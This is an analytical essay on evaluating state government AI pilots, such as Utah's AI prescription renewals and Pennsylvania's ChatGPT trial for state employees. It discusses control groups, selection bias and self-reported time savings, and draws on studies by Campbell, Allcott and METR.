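# Do State AI Pilot Programs Produce Evidence That Can Justify Wider Adoption?

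## What a state AI pilot is and what it would have to show

A state AI pilot is an AI deployment that a state government limits in time, place or number of users and presents as a test. American states have run such pilots in prescribing, public offices, schools and benefit programs. Officials and companies then cite the pilots as grounds for using the same systems more widely, usually appealing to the old idea of a state as a laboratory for the rest of the country.

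The idea of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). A 1925 Oklahoma law barred anyone from making or selling ice without a license, and let a state commission refuse a license where existing plants already met the need. The New State Ice Company, which held a license, sued a competitor, Liebmann, who had set up in Oklahoma City without one. The majority struck down the restriction and held that a state cannot excuse an infringement of constitutional liberty by calling the law an experiment. The country was deep in the Depression, and some businessmen thought recovery impossible unless government limited entry to overcrowded industries. Brandeis wrote in his dissent that "nobody knows" whether they were right, and that states should therefore be free to find out. He argued that "a single courageous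 State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" "without risk to the rest of the country". The Court never overruled the decision, but according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, later rulings that accept broad legislative authority have effectively superseded it.

Brandeis wanted the Court to let Oklahoma try the licenses, but the passage doesn't explain how Oklahoma or anyone else would learn whether they helped. The ice company's lawyers argued that conditions in the industry had improved since 1925 and that it was fair to assume most of the improvement came from the law. Liebmann's lawyers replied that the ice makers could have made all of these improvements without the law. Neither side compared Oklahoma's ice trade with that of a state without such a law.

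The image of states as laboratories is now used in two ways in arguments about AI. One is to defend state regulation. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* invokes the "laboratories of democracy" against a proposal to stop states from making their own AI rules. Thierer argues in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that the ideal fails when one or two large states effectively set the standard for every firm in the country. His objection concerns Brandeis's condition that other states bear no risk, and it applies more strongly to a rule that binds national developers than to a trial inside one state's clinics.

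People also use the laboratory image to justify trying a product. When Utah let Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions in January 2026, the state promised to share findings that would inform state and federal policy (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026), and the company's co-chief executive hoped that other states would follow. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes the wider approach, in which companies test new technology under customized oversight while officials study what rules the state might need. The Liberty Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, also cites Brandeis, and says a Georgia law that legalized AI eye exams for contact lenses sounds like a great idea "if it actually works". Calling states laboratories does not help establish whether the exams work.

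### Four kinds of pilot

Governments use the word "pilot" for different arrangements. Sometimes government staff use an AI tool in their own work, as when Pennsylvania gave a group of state employees ChatGPT. Sometimes a state excuses a company from a law. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, the company behind the prescription system, as long as Doctronic keeps to a contract. A state may also pay for an AI service for schools or residents, as Indiana did when it gave schools grants to try AI tutoring platforms. And the federal government may run a program in states it chooses. In Medicare's WISeR model, for example, companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments in six states.

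The type of pilot affects what evidence it can produce. An agency that gives a tool to some of its staff can directly observe both those who have it and those who don't. A state that exempts a company from a law sees mostly what the contract requires the company to share. A school pilot can fail because students never open the software, which is different from the software failing to teach them. When the federal government picks a few states for a program, the others can serve as a comparison group, though its reasons for picking those few may bias the results.

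Most of the documented cases are American. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of policy pilots for the British government, gave one reason that still seems right: a federal structure lets individual states run fairly large trials on their own authority, and the United States had been doing so for much longer than Britain.

Two legal devices come up repeatedly. A waiver demonstration is a program in which a government suspends some legal requirements so that people can try and study a different policy. The federal government used such waivers in welfare and Medicaid long before anyone proposed them for AI. A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies operate under relaxed rules and supervision for a fixed period. *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, a comparison by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI laws, gives this period as 12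 months in Utah, with a possible 12-month extension, and three years in Texas, also extendable. Utah calls its contract with each company a "regulatory mitigation agreement". *Testing the Future of AI*, from the law and consulting firm Manatt, distinguishes sandboxes, which test a system in a controlled environment, from "regulatory relief" programs, which test it in the real world. It notes that some states call the second kind a sandbox too, and for convenience it uses that name for both. The distinction still matters because people in regulatory relief programs receive real prescriptions and advice.

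### How to tell whether a pilot had an effect

Suppose a state labor department adds a chatbot to the web pages of ten local offices to answer questions about unemployment benefits. Together, the offices took 10,000 calls a month before the chatbot was added and 8,000 a month six months later. The department could issue a press release reporting only that calls fell by 20%.

Ten other offices, which have no chatbot, also took 10,000 calls a month at the start. They now take 8,500, a fall of 15%, perhaps because fewer people are losing their jobs. The chatbot's effect is then about

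(−20%) − (−15%) = −5 percentage points,

or 500 calls a month, a quarter of what the before-and-after figure suggested.

The counterfactual is what would have happened in the first ten offices without the chatbot. Nobody can observe it, so the department estimates it from a control group, meaning comparable people or places without the intervention. Here the estimate is 8,500 calls. It is only as good as the assumption that calls would otherwise have followed the same trend in both sets of offices. If the department gave the chatbot to offices whose managers asked for it, those managers may have been cutting calls in other ways too. This would be selection bias, the error that comes from studying people or places that differ systematically from those in the comparison group. If the department instead chose offices that had just had their worst month on record, calls would probably have dropped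 anyway, since ordinary months tend to follow extreme ones.

Random assignment deals with both problems. The department randomly chooses which offices get the chatbot, so the two groups differ only by chance, and a statistician can calculate how big a difference chance would produce. With twenty offices whose call volumes vary widely from month to month, chance alone might well produce a 5-point difference, but this would be much less likely with two hundred offices.

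Comparisons can change how a program's results look, as Campbell (1969) showed in *Reforms as Experiments* when he reexamined a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. The state had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and the governor responded with unusually severe enforcement. The next year there were 284 deaths, and the governor announced that the program had saved 40 lives and was definitely worthwhile. Campbell pointed out that deaths will usually fall after a record year, whatever the police do. The drop was also barely larger than several others in the same decade, and deaths fell in four comparable states as well. He still concluded that the crackdown had some effect, because Connecticut's death rate kept falling faster than the rates in those states over the next few years.

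Campbell could make the comparison because the four other states had not cracked down at the same time. This complicates the idea of states as laboratories, because a state's experiment is easiest to interpret while other states hold off and keep comparable records. A pilot that spreads quickly loses its control group. Campbell also observed that officials running pilot projects tended to keep records only on the places that got the program.

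Evaluators distinguish internal validity, which is whether the measured effect is the true effect among those studied, from external validity, which is whether that effect would hold for other people, places, times or operators. The standard catalog of threats to both is Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, which checks 16 research designs against 12 common threats. Random assignment protects internal validity but does little for external validity. Campbell also warned that a copy of a program may leave out the component that produced the result, a threat to external validity that applies especially well to AI. Suppose the chatbot saved those 500 calls because a clerk corrected its answers every Friday. A second state that bought only the software would lack those corrections and might not get the same result.

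### Four questions for the laboratory claim

To get from a trial in one state to a justified decision in another, someone has to answer four questions.

- Did it work here? The measured effect has to be real among the people who took part.
- Would it work there? The effect has to survive different residents, staff, laws and versions of the software.
- Did its results cause others to adopt it? A state may adopt a policy because of evidence about its results elsewhere, which political scientists call learning. It may also adopt because it admires or competes with the first state, or because a lobbyist arrives with a finished bill. If it would have adopted whatever the pilot found, the evidence did no work, however good it was.
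- Could the answer still have been no? If nobody was prepared to end or change the program, the pilot was not much of a test.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others, because a careful trial can go unread and a dozen states can copy one that produced no usable data.

The possibility of a "no" is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a pilot without it can look the same as a pilot with it. Jowell's rule was that if a policy is effectively "cast in stone", a pilot is redundant and the government ought not to run one. Jowell's review found British pilots that had never had a real chance of influencing the policy in time. It also urged ministers to count a pilot that exposes a bad policy as a success, since it may have averted a larger failure. Some pilots have other purposes from the start. PIRU, a British policy research unit, lists getting local change going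 early, showing others how best to implement a policy, and learning how to run one. These are all reasonable purposes, but they assume that the policy is going ahead.

Campbell attributed the difference to the administrator's position. "Trapped" administrators have promised in advance that the reform will work and cannot risk an honest evaluation. He gave them mock advice: gather grateful testimonials, start in the worst year, and compare people who finished the program with those who dropped out. "Experimental" administrators commit to solving the problem and name a second policy that they will try if the first shows no improvement after, say, five years. This suggests checking whether a state wrote down, before its AI pilot began, what result would end the pilot and what it would try next.

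The signs are mixed on whether states are open to negative results from AI pilots. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), complained that too many state leaders decide how to implement AI before settling whether a system is appropriate to use at all. Utah's January announcement described an effort that "aims to demonstrate" that AI can improve care, wording that suggests officials expected a positive result. But a press release is weak evidence of how officials will respond to the data, and this one also promised a rigorous evaluation. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah announced new clinical pilots along with outside evaluators in October. Evaluators with no stake in the product should find it easier to report bad results.

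### Feasibility, safety and benefit

People who report that a pilot "worked" may mean that the system ran, that it harmed nobody, or that it left people better off. Each claim needs different evidence.

Feasibility means that the tool works in an ordinary office with ordinary staff, and that people use it. A small pilot can settle this in weeks without a control group, because the labor department will notice if its chatbot crashes or residents ignore it. Jowell's review called such trials "process pilots" and reserved "impact pilots" for trials that measure a policy's effects against a counterfactual.

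Safety is how often and how badly the system hurts people, preferably compared with the harm the existing arrangement does. Small pilots measure rare harms poorly. If the true chance of serious harm per use is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So 300 uses without serious harm rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such uses. This assumes that somebody would notice the harm, but if a chatbot wrongly tells a resident that she is ineligible, she may never apply and the error may go unnoticed. And if a clerk reads every reply before it goes out, the pilot measures the safety of the chatbot and the clerk together, so it doesn't show how safe the chatbot would be alone.

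To show benefit, a pilot has to estimate what would have happened without the AI and measure an outcome that matters. Those 500 missing calls might come from people who got a good answer online or from people who gave up. The department would have to check whether eligible residents received their money, and how soon.

A pilot can therefore settle one of these matters and leave the others open. About three months into the prescription pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence on benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

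The evidence a pilot needs to produce depends on the decision it will inform. A legislature deciding whether to lift a legal barrier mostly needs to know whether the service is safe, and it can argue that patients and clinics will judge for themselves whether the service is worth having. ETO describes sandboxes in roughly this way, as trials after which the government may loosen the rules if a system stayed within safe bounds while they were relaxed. An agency also needs evidence of benefit if it spends public money on a tool or makes the tool residents' only way to reach the agency.

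The reporting duties that ETO describes are more useful to the legislature than to the agency. Texas requires quarterly reports on system performance, risk mitigation and consumer feedback, and Utah's law requires companies to report incidents such as consumer harm and privacy breaches. Neither list includes a comparison group. Individual agreements can require more, and Utah's with Doctronic covers medication adherence and costs. But a company could meet every duty on either list without showing whether the tool is better than what a neighboring state's residents already have.

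## Which states run pilots, and who takes part

Each state has a reason to let another run an AI pilot first. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) makes the classic version of this argument. A state that tries a new policy bears the whole cost of the trial and any political damage if the policy fails, while every state can learn from the result. Officials who want to keep their jobs can wait and copy whatever succeeds.

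Suppose a careful test of an AI tool costs 5 and the result is worth 1 to each of the 50 states. The country as a whole gains 50 − 5 = 45, but a state that pays for the test alone loses 4, while the other 49 each gain 1 for free. Six states could split the cost and each still gain, though each would gain more if others paid.

Strumpf (2002) later made the argument more exact in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, using a model of two regional governments that can each see the results of the other's experiment. In the model, the governments usually experiment too little. The shortfall is worse when a policy tends to do equally well or badly in both places, because each government can then rely on the other's result instead of running its own experiment. This is a problem for the idea of states as laboratories, because results carry over best between similar states,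 which also have the most reason to wait for each other.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013), a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, lets each state choose which version of a policy to test as well as whether to test one. Earlier models left out the choice of version. Suppose a successful policy is worth 36 to a state, a test costs 9, and one test in three succeeds. A state on its own would run the test, because its expected value is 36/3 = 12. If a neighbor with identical needs is already testing, the state can copy the neighbor's policy if it works, so its own test matters only if it succeeds and the neighbor's fails. The chance of that is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the test is worth only 8, which is less than it costs, and the state waits.

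But the neighbor might design its policy so narrowly that the state would lose 9 from poor fit by copying it. When both tests succeed, which happens one time in nine, the state can avoid that loss by using its own policy, a gain worth 1 on average. This raises the value of the state's own test to 9, just enough to cover its cost. So each state can push the other to experiment by making its own policy harder to copy. In the model, moderately similar states both do this, although both would be better off if they agreed to test the policies that suit them best.

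A state may plausibly fit a pilot to its own laws and clinics and give little thought to whether anyone else could use the result, though officials seem unlikely to design a worse pilot just to make a neighbor run its own. Callander described the choice to tailor a policy to Andrews (2015), who wrote about the model for Stanford's business school: "So I choose a policy that fits me perfectly".

The theory also assumes that the state pays for the test. In Utah's prescription pilot, Doctronic supplies the software, and the company's own physicians check its decisions. A company that hopes to sell in fifty states has good reason to want results that apply in all of them, which reduces the free-riding problem. But it profits from the results only if they favor its product.

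### Being first, and admitting failure

States can also gain from a pilot in ways that their neighbors can't share. A state that welcomes AI companies may get jobs and tax revenue, and its governor gets the credit for being first. *On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations* (2005) models the political motive. In the model, politicians competing for federal office use new policies to show voters how able they are, so states may innovate more often than a single national government would. Strumpf found that political ambition could also lead to less experimentation, depending on how one models the elections.

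If going first is worth 6 in the earlier example, the state's net benefit becomes 1 + 6 − 5 = 2, and it runs the test. But the 6 probably depends on a launch that looks like a success. If the tool fails, that result is still worth 49 in total to the other states, but the state that publishes it may lose much of its 6. A state that runs a pilot in order to be first therefore has less reason to report a bad result.

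Chinese officials face a strong version of these incentives. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 policy experiments that central ministries started between 1980 and 2020. Local politicians who took part in successful experiments had a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, and those who took part in failed ones got no comparable benefit. About 46% of the experiments never became national policy, and the government usually stopped expanding these without explicitly canceling them.

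Requiring states to publish everything could reduce the number of pilots. In Callander and Harstad's model, a state is more tempted to wait when it can learn more easily from a neighbor's test, so both states can be better off if some of the lesson stays private. In the model, the best outcome is also possible without federal control if a state that copies a policy pays enough to the state that developed it. But these payments reward only success, so a federal agency or foundation that wanted to learn about failures would have to pay for published results whether or not the pilot succeeded.

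A national government can also avoid free-riding by running the trials itself, as Medicare does in the six WISeR states. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, point out that centralized governments regularly test policies in selected districts, although Brandeis implied that only a federal system could confine a trial's risk to one place. In the paper's model, a national government usually experiments at least as much as independent local governments do, and often too much, because a candidate can win a national election while imposing risky trials on districts whose votes the candidate doesn't need.

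### How a pilot ends up in favorable conditions

Doctronic approached Utah with its proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-chief executive, said that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox" and that its officials were friendly to technology, data-driven and collaborative. These are sensible reasons to choose Utah, and a company hoping to avoid scrutiny probably wouldn't cite officials' interest in data. But they also make the pilot likely to go more smoothly there than in a state where regulators are hostile or unavailable to answer the company's questions. The next sites may be similar to Utah, since the company has talked to regulators in Arizona and named Texas and Wyoming as states with similar programs.

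Utah then chose the company from among those that applied. Its AI office takes applications in any sector from companies whose products lack a good legal route under current state law, and officials vet a detailed deployment and safety plan. This protects patients, but it also means that the pilot tests a company capable of writing such a plan. A state that later admits every vendor would probably get some weaker ones. Some of the people most likely to be skeptical had no part in the choice. Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which called in April for the program's immediate suspension, said it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live.

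Someone also has to choose the tasks, and it is natural to begin with easy ones. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, called its first drug list "very conservative" and said that the company had left out all injectables for safety's sake. But an error rate on easy cases is a poor guide to the rate on hard ones. If a tool errs on 1 easy case in 100 and 1 hard case in 10, and hard cases make up a fifth of ordinary work, its error rate in ordinary work will be

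0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

nearly three times what a pilot on easy cases would measure.

Finally, people choose whether to use the tool. Patients who try an AI prescription service are probably more comfortable with software, and perhaps better at describing their own health, than those who phone the clinic. Pavelle called repeat use "off the charts", with many people returning almost at once to renew a second or third prescription. This is good evidence that those patients like the service, but a count of renewals gives them more weight than people who gave up after one try, because each satisfied patient adds several renewals.

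Choices like these can produce a large error even if nobody cheats. Imagine that a tool would be worth 10 a year to each of 3 states and 2 a year to each of 7 others, and that the first three, which suspect as much, volunteer for a trial. However well they run it, they will measure a benefit of 10. The average over all ten states is

(3 × 10 + 7 × 2) / 10 = 4.4.

Each of the other seven states should expect a benefit of only 2 a year. If the tool costs 4 a year, the three volunteers are right to buy it, but each of the seven would lose 2 a year by doing the same. Repeating the trial in all three willing states would give 10 each time, which would seem to confirm that every state would gain 10.

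### How large the error can be

Measuring this error requires trials of the same program at many sites, both early and late. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses 111 randomized trials of a program from Opower, a company that mails households letters comparing their energy use with that of similar homes nearby and giving tips for saving energy. Electric utilities ran the trials, which involved 8.6 million households by February 2013. Only about 0.6% of the households that got the letters opted out in the first year, so customers did almost no selecting, and any bias had to come from the choice of sites.

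The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten to forecast the effect at the others. Even after adjusting for differences between households, the forecasts were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. In a national program, that error would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The early trials gave accurate results for their own customers, but even ten replications around the country were a poor guide to the effect on customers elsewhere.

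Early sites did better for several reasons, and only some of the selection was deliberate. Many utilities sent the first letters to heavy users, who had the most to save, and wrote to other customers later. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were also more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for the first results, and their customers responded less. Opower's founders had to talk to between 50 and 100 utilities to get their first ten, and had little idea where the letters would work best. Early state AI pilots could also do better than later ones without anyone intending it, because the places most eager to try a tool are often those where people are most ready to use it.

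Allcott also gives an example from medicine, which is closer to Utah's case. Two large trials in the 1990s found that an operation on the carotid artery in the neck was relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. The trials had admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

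None of this justifies replacing randomized trials with rougher studies in more typical places. Allcott also compared customers' electricity use before and after the letters arrived, and this was less accurate than using randomized results from other sites.

Wang and Yang found heavy selection in China as well. In 80.7% of experiments, the trial sites were richer on average than the places left out, and the difference was statistically significant in about half of all experiments. Experiments in which local governments volunteered were less representative than those where the central government assigned the sites, but political ties also affected assignment. A ministry placed 28.8% more experiments in a province after gaining a minister who had once worked there. Local governments also spent about 5% more on the relevant policy area during a trial, and Wang and Yang saw no such increase in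 other places when the policy went national.

The policies' estimated effect on local economic growth fell by 74% once they spread beyond the trial sites. The central government did not fully correct for this, and a policy was more likely to go national if its trial sites were unusually rich. If a trial county's land revenue doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to spread nationwide.

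The 74% figure shouldn't be applied to American AI pilots. Wang and Yang had to estimate growth effects without random assignment, and no central party decides whether to promote an American governor. They also cite the economists DellaVigna and Kim, who found only limited selection of this kind among the American states that lead in new policies. Still, the extra spending has an obvious counterpart in AI, since a company's engineers are likely to give its first site more attention than its fortieth.

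### The case for starting where success is likely

Starting in a favorable place is often sensible. Allcott defends the utilities for doing so, arguing that when a company can serve only a few customers at first, or nobody knows whether the program works, sending it to the most responsive people gets the most from each dollar. The argument is stronger for a tool that can hurt people, because careful clinics and an attentive regulator are more likely to catch its errors. Failure there is also informative, since the state can then drop the tool without testing it in more difficult places.

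Wang and Yang tested some defenses of this kind against the Chinese record and found that they explained little. Simpler experiments had slightly less representative sites than complicated ones, the opposite of what we would expect if ministries picked rich places because difficult trials need capable local governments. The skew was also greater where the government had set no timetable for a national rollout, so ministries were not just showing off policies they had already settled on. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the selection to political incentives, such as local leaders' hopes of promotion.

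The defense justifies the choice of the first site, but not adopting a tool everywhere based on that site's results. After a success in an easy place, the state knows the tool can work but still has to find out how often it does. It could choose the next sites by lottery from all the offices or counties that would eventually get the tool. In Allcott's data, even a fairly small number of randomly chosen sites gave noticeably better predictions than the same number of early volunteers.

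Getting the chosen sites to agree is difficult. When evaluators of a federal job-training program approached 200 local sites in the 1980s about running randomized trials, only 16 took part. States have an advantage when they test tools for their own staff, because a governor can tell an agency to participate but can't require a private clinic to.

### What state AI offices can evaluate

Many of the officials who would organize such a trial lack the authority, staff or money for it. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers surveyed AI officers in 33 states and territories, and StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reported the results in November. Of those who responded, 72% have jurisdiction over all executive agencies, but only 44% can set statewide AI policy on their own, and just over half can enforce it.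 Three quarters named too few staff as one of their biggest challenges, and 56% said their state has no dedicated AI budget. The jobs are also new, with 76% of respondents the first to hold the position as their state now defines it. The states that didn't respond may be even worse off.

These offices seem better prepared to screen a tool than to evaluate it. In the survey, 83% said their state has a process for reviewing agencies' proposed uses of AI. A review before launch is a good time to require a comparison group and a record of how often staff make mistakes without the tool, and doing so takes little effort. But someone has to analyze the data months later, and an office without a budget may have to leave that to the vendor. Even Utah's first published results relied on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has also started an independent review.

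Some designs need few extra staff. StateScoop reports that New York piloted AI training in eight agencies, then extended it in April to the state's whole workforce of more than 100,000. A state that expands in stages like this can choose the first agencies at random and use the rest as a control group until they join. All the agencies, including those still waiting, would have to keep the same records throughout, and an AI officer who can't enforce statewide policy may struggle to make them do it.

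## What pilots in government offices measure, and against what

Pennsylvania also brought state employees into its AI pilot in stages, so it could have used those still waiting as a control group, but it didn't. In January 2024 the state invited everyone in its Office of Administration to try ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organizations. Officials hand-picked a first group of volunteers, who started in March, and the rest joined from August, along with employees of other agencies. By March 2025, 175 people in 14 agencies had received the tool, and participants estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes a day, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025).

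The 95 minutes come from an exit survey, for which each person had to guess how long the day's tasks would have taken without ChatGPT. Participants also answered a survey every other week for about eight weeks, and some joined focus groups or interviews. But the published results include no timed work and no comparison with colleagues who were still waiting for the tool.

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's publicity said that employees saved 95 minutes on days when they used generative AI. *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026) converts this to roughly eight hours a week, which would require everyone to use ChatGPT all five working days. But 48% of participants were "sporadic" users, who used it only as needed. Somebody who used it two days a week would save a little over three hours.

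Only 136 of the 175 gave the state any feedback. The state classed 4% of participants as nonusers but warned that this was probably too low, since people who gave up on ChatGPT may also have ignored the surveys. If the 39 silent employees saved nothing, the average falls to

95 × 136/175 ≈ 74 minutes,

and that assumes that all 136 answered the question about time.

The participants were also volunteers, and they tended to have postgraduate degrees. People who sign up for a writing tool probably have more writing to do than their colleagues, or like new software more. The state cautioned that participants were not a representative sample and that their experiences could not predict those of all employees. The same problem may have appeared within the pilot. During the first phase, about 50 human resources and technology staff reported saving 105 minutes a day, according to the Commonwealth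 of Pennsylvania, so the average dropped somewhat as the pilot reached other offices. But the drop is small, and both numbers are guesses.

A saving of 95 minutes is about a fifth of a 7.5-hour day. If employees saved that much and spent it on more of the same work, their agencies should have been able to see an increase in the number of applications processed or job descriptions reviewed. The state gave examples instead. Staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate 93 technology policies, totaling more than 500 pages, into 34. That is useful, but the state didn't estimate how long the job would have taken otherwise. Other uses went badly, as when one employee asked legal questions and kept getting cases that did not exist. Time spent checking such answers should count against the savings, and it's hard to know whether participants subtracted it.

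### North Carolina's and Nebraska's figures

The North Carolina Treasurer's office ran a smaller pilot, modeled on Pennsylvania's, between March and June 2025. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that 36 employees took part, while North State Journal's *State treasurer shares report on OpenAI pilot program* (2025) reports 26. Participants estimated that they saved 15 to 30 minutes a day at first and 30 to 60 minutes or more by the end. The pilot collected 38 surveys, about one per person, so some of this increase could come from different people answering at different times.

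The office also borrowed heavily from Pennsylvania's report. It gives the same shares of satisfied participants (85%), sporadic users (48%) and nonusers (4%). The matching figures may be a coincidence, but the office also credits a pilot participant with a remark about making "the final product more fitting for the target audience", which is part of a longer quotation from a Pennsylvania employee. This makes it harder to tell which findings describe North Carolina.

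When the Treasurer, Brad Briner, presented the results, he estimated that productivity had risen by about 10%, but the office's report contains no measure of productivity. Ten percent of an eight-hour day is 48 minutes, so Briner may have restated the time estimates. Saved time raises productivity only if people use it to get more or better work done. In 2026 the office said it expected to replicate the increase across the whole department, according to Greater Diversity News' *NC Treasurer’s office expands use of AI throughout the agency*. That prediction applies volunteers' guesses to colleagues who had not volunteered.

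One result did concern output. Staff used ChatGPT to search for unclaimed property, money that the state holds for owners it can't find, and identified potential property worth millions of dollars. To measure the benefit, the office would need to know how much its usual searches would have found in the same months, and how much of the money reached its owners. The report's praise for speed also needs checking against quality. One participant said that comparing two documents now took 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes, but another said that the changes ChatGPT found were "not always complete", so an auditor who must catch every change still has to read both documents.

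OpenAI supplied the software free for the test and led some of the training. The NC Department of State Treasurer (2025) called North Carolina Central University's analysis "independent" and "third-party", and then said that the office, the university and OpenAI would work together on the fuller report. OpenAI publicized the headline figures before the university had released its analysis. None of this suggests that anybody invented numbers, but a vendor can influence which questions go into a survey and which answers go into a press release, and it has little reason to ask about employees who stopped using its product.

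Nebraska's usage figures don't depend on anybody's memory, but the state's numbers have a different weakness. From May through August 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles ran an AI assistant from Tyler Technologies, a company that sells software to governments. StateScoop's *After successful DMV pilot, Nebraska expands Tyler Technologies AI tools statewide* (2026) reports over 88,000 questions from more than 38,000 users, and more than 3,400 referrals to online services. The department's deputy director said the assistant had helped cut calls by 20% "in some areas".

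A count of questions answered includes those answered wrongly. There were about 4 referrals for every 100 questions, and a referral isn't a completed renewal. Some of the people referred would have found the online form anyway, because they were already on the department's website.

The fall in calls looks like the best evidence of a benefit, but the published figure has neither a comparison period nor a total. Calls to a motor-vehicle office can change with the season or a new fee, as in the labor department example, where most of a 20% drop had nothing to do with the chatbot. A fall "in some areas" can also be offset by increases in others. Suppose a department has ten areas with 1,000 calls each, and after the launch three fall to 800 while the other seven rise to about 1,086. The department can truthfully report a 20% fall in some areas, although the total hasn't changed. Nebraska's overall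 calls may well have fallen, but the published figure doesn't establish it. The state could have found out quite cheaply by switching the assistant on in some randomly chosen weeks and off in others, and counting all calls.

### How well people judge their own time savings

Surveys can reliably measure time savings only if people can tell how much time a tool saves them. The best-known test of whether they can comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with even odds, whether AI could be used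 on each task.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

METR's study relied on self-reports too, because the programmers logged their own time on each task, although most also recorded their screens. It differed from Pennsylvania's survey in what it asked people to report. People can record fairly well how long a task took, but they can't observe how long it would have taken under the other condition. METR's study estimated that by randomly assigning tasks to the two conditions, whereas Pennsylvania's survey left employees to imagine it.

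This result doesn't show that ChatGPT slowed Pennsylvania's employees down. The programmers knew their code extremely well and worked to strict quality standards, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. An employee drafting a routine letter has more to gain, and the tools have improved a great deal since early 2025. But employees elsewhere could probably also be sincere and unanimous in thinking a tool saved them time when it slowed them down, so officials can't correct a survey estimate just by lowering it.

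METR tried to update the result and ran into selection bias. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and the new ones about 4% faster, though chance could explain either result. But METR (2026) considered the data unreliable for estimating the size of the speedup, because some programmers refused to join a study that might make them work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one never finished any task randomly assigned to be done without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the bias worse. A participant in the first study also described holding back tasks in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so the bias had probably begun by then.

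METR's bias probably runs in the opposite direction from Pennsylvania's. Pennsylvania heard mostly from people keen to have the tool, which probably inflates its estimate. METR lost many of the people and tasks that benefited most, so it thinks the true speedup is larger than it measured. A state can therefore wait too long to run a controlled test, because employees who rely on a chatbot may refuse to give it up, while those who have never had one lose nothing by waiting another three months.

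Since then METR has turned partly to questionnaires. In METR's (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects.

### What British departments found with Copilot

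The British government has tested an office assistant on more people than any of these states. Between October and December 2024, 20,000 civil servants in 12 organizations received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a chatbot to programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) found an average saving of 26 minutes a day, but as in Pennsylvania, users estimated this themselves. About 7,100 people answered a survey by picking a range, from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour, and analysts averaged the midpoints. There was no comparison group. Microsoft nevertheless described the result as a significant productivity boost if scaled across the public workforce.

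The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organizations, studied its own 1,000 licenses more closely. It gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected employees, and asked everyone to keep a diary of each task they did with Copilot during one week. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that 300 people returned usable diaries. Volunteers were about twice as likely to do so as the randomly selected users, which skewed the sample toward people who were keen to use Copilot.

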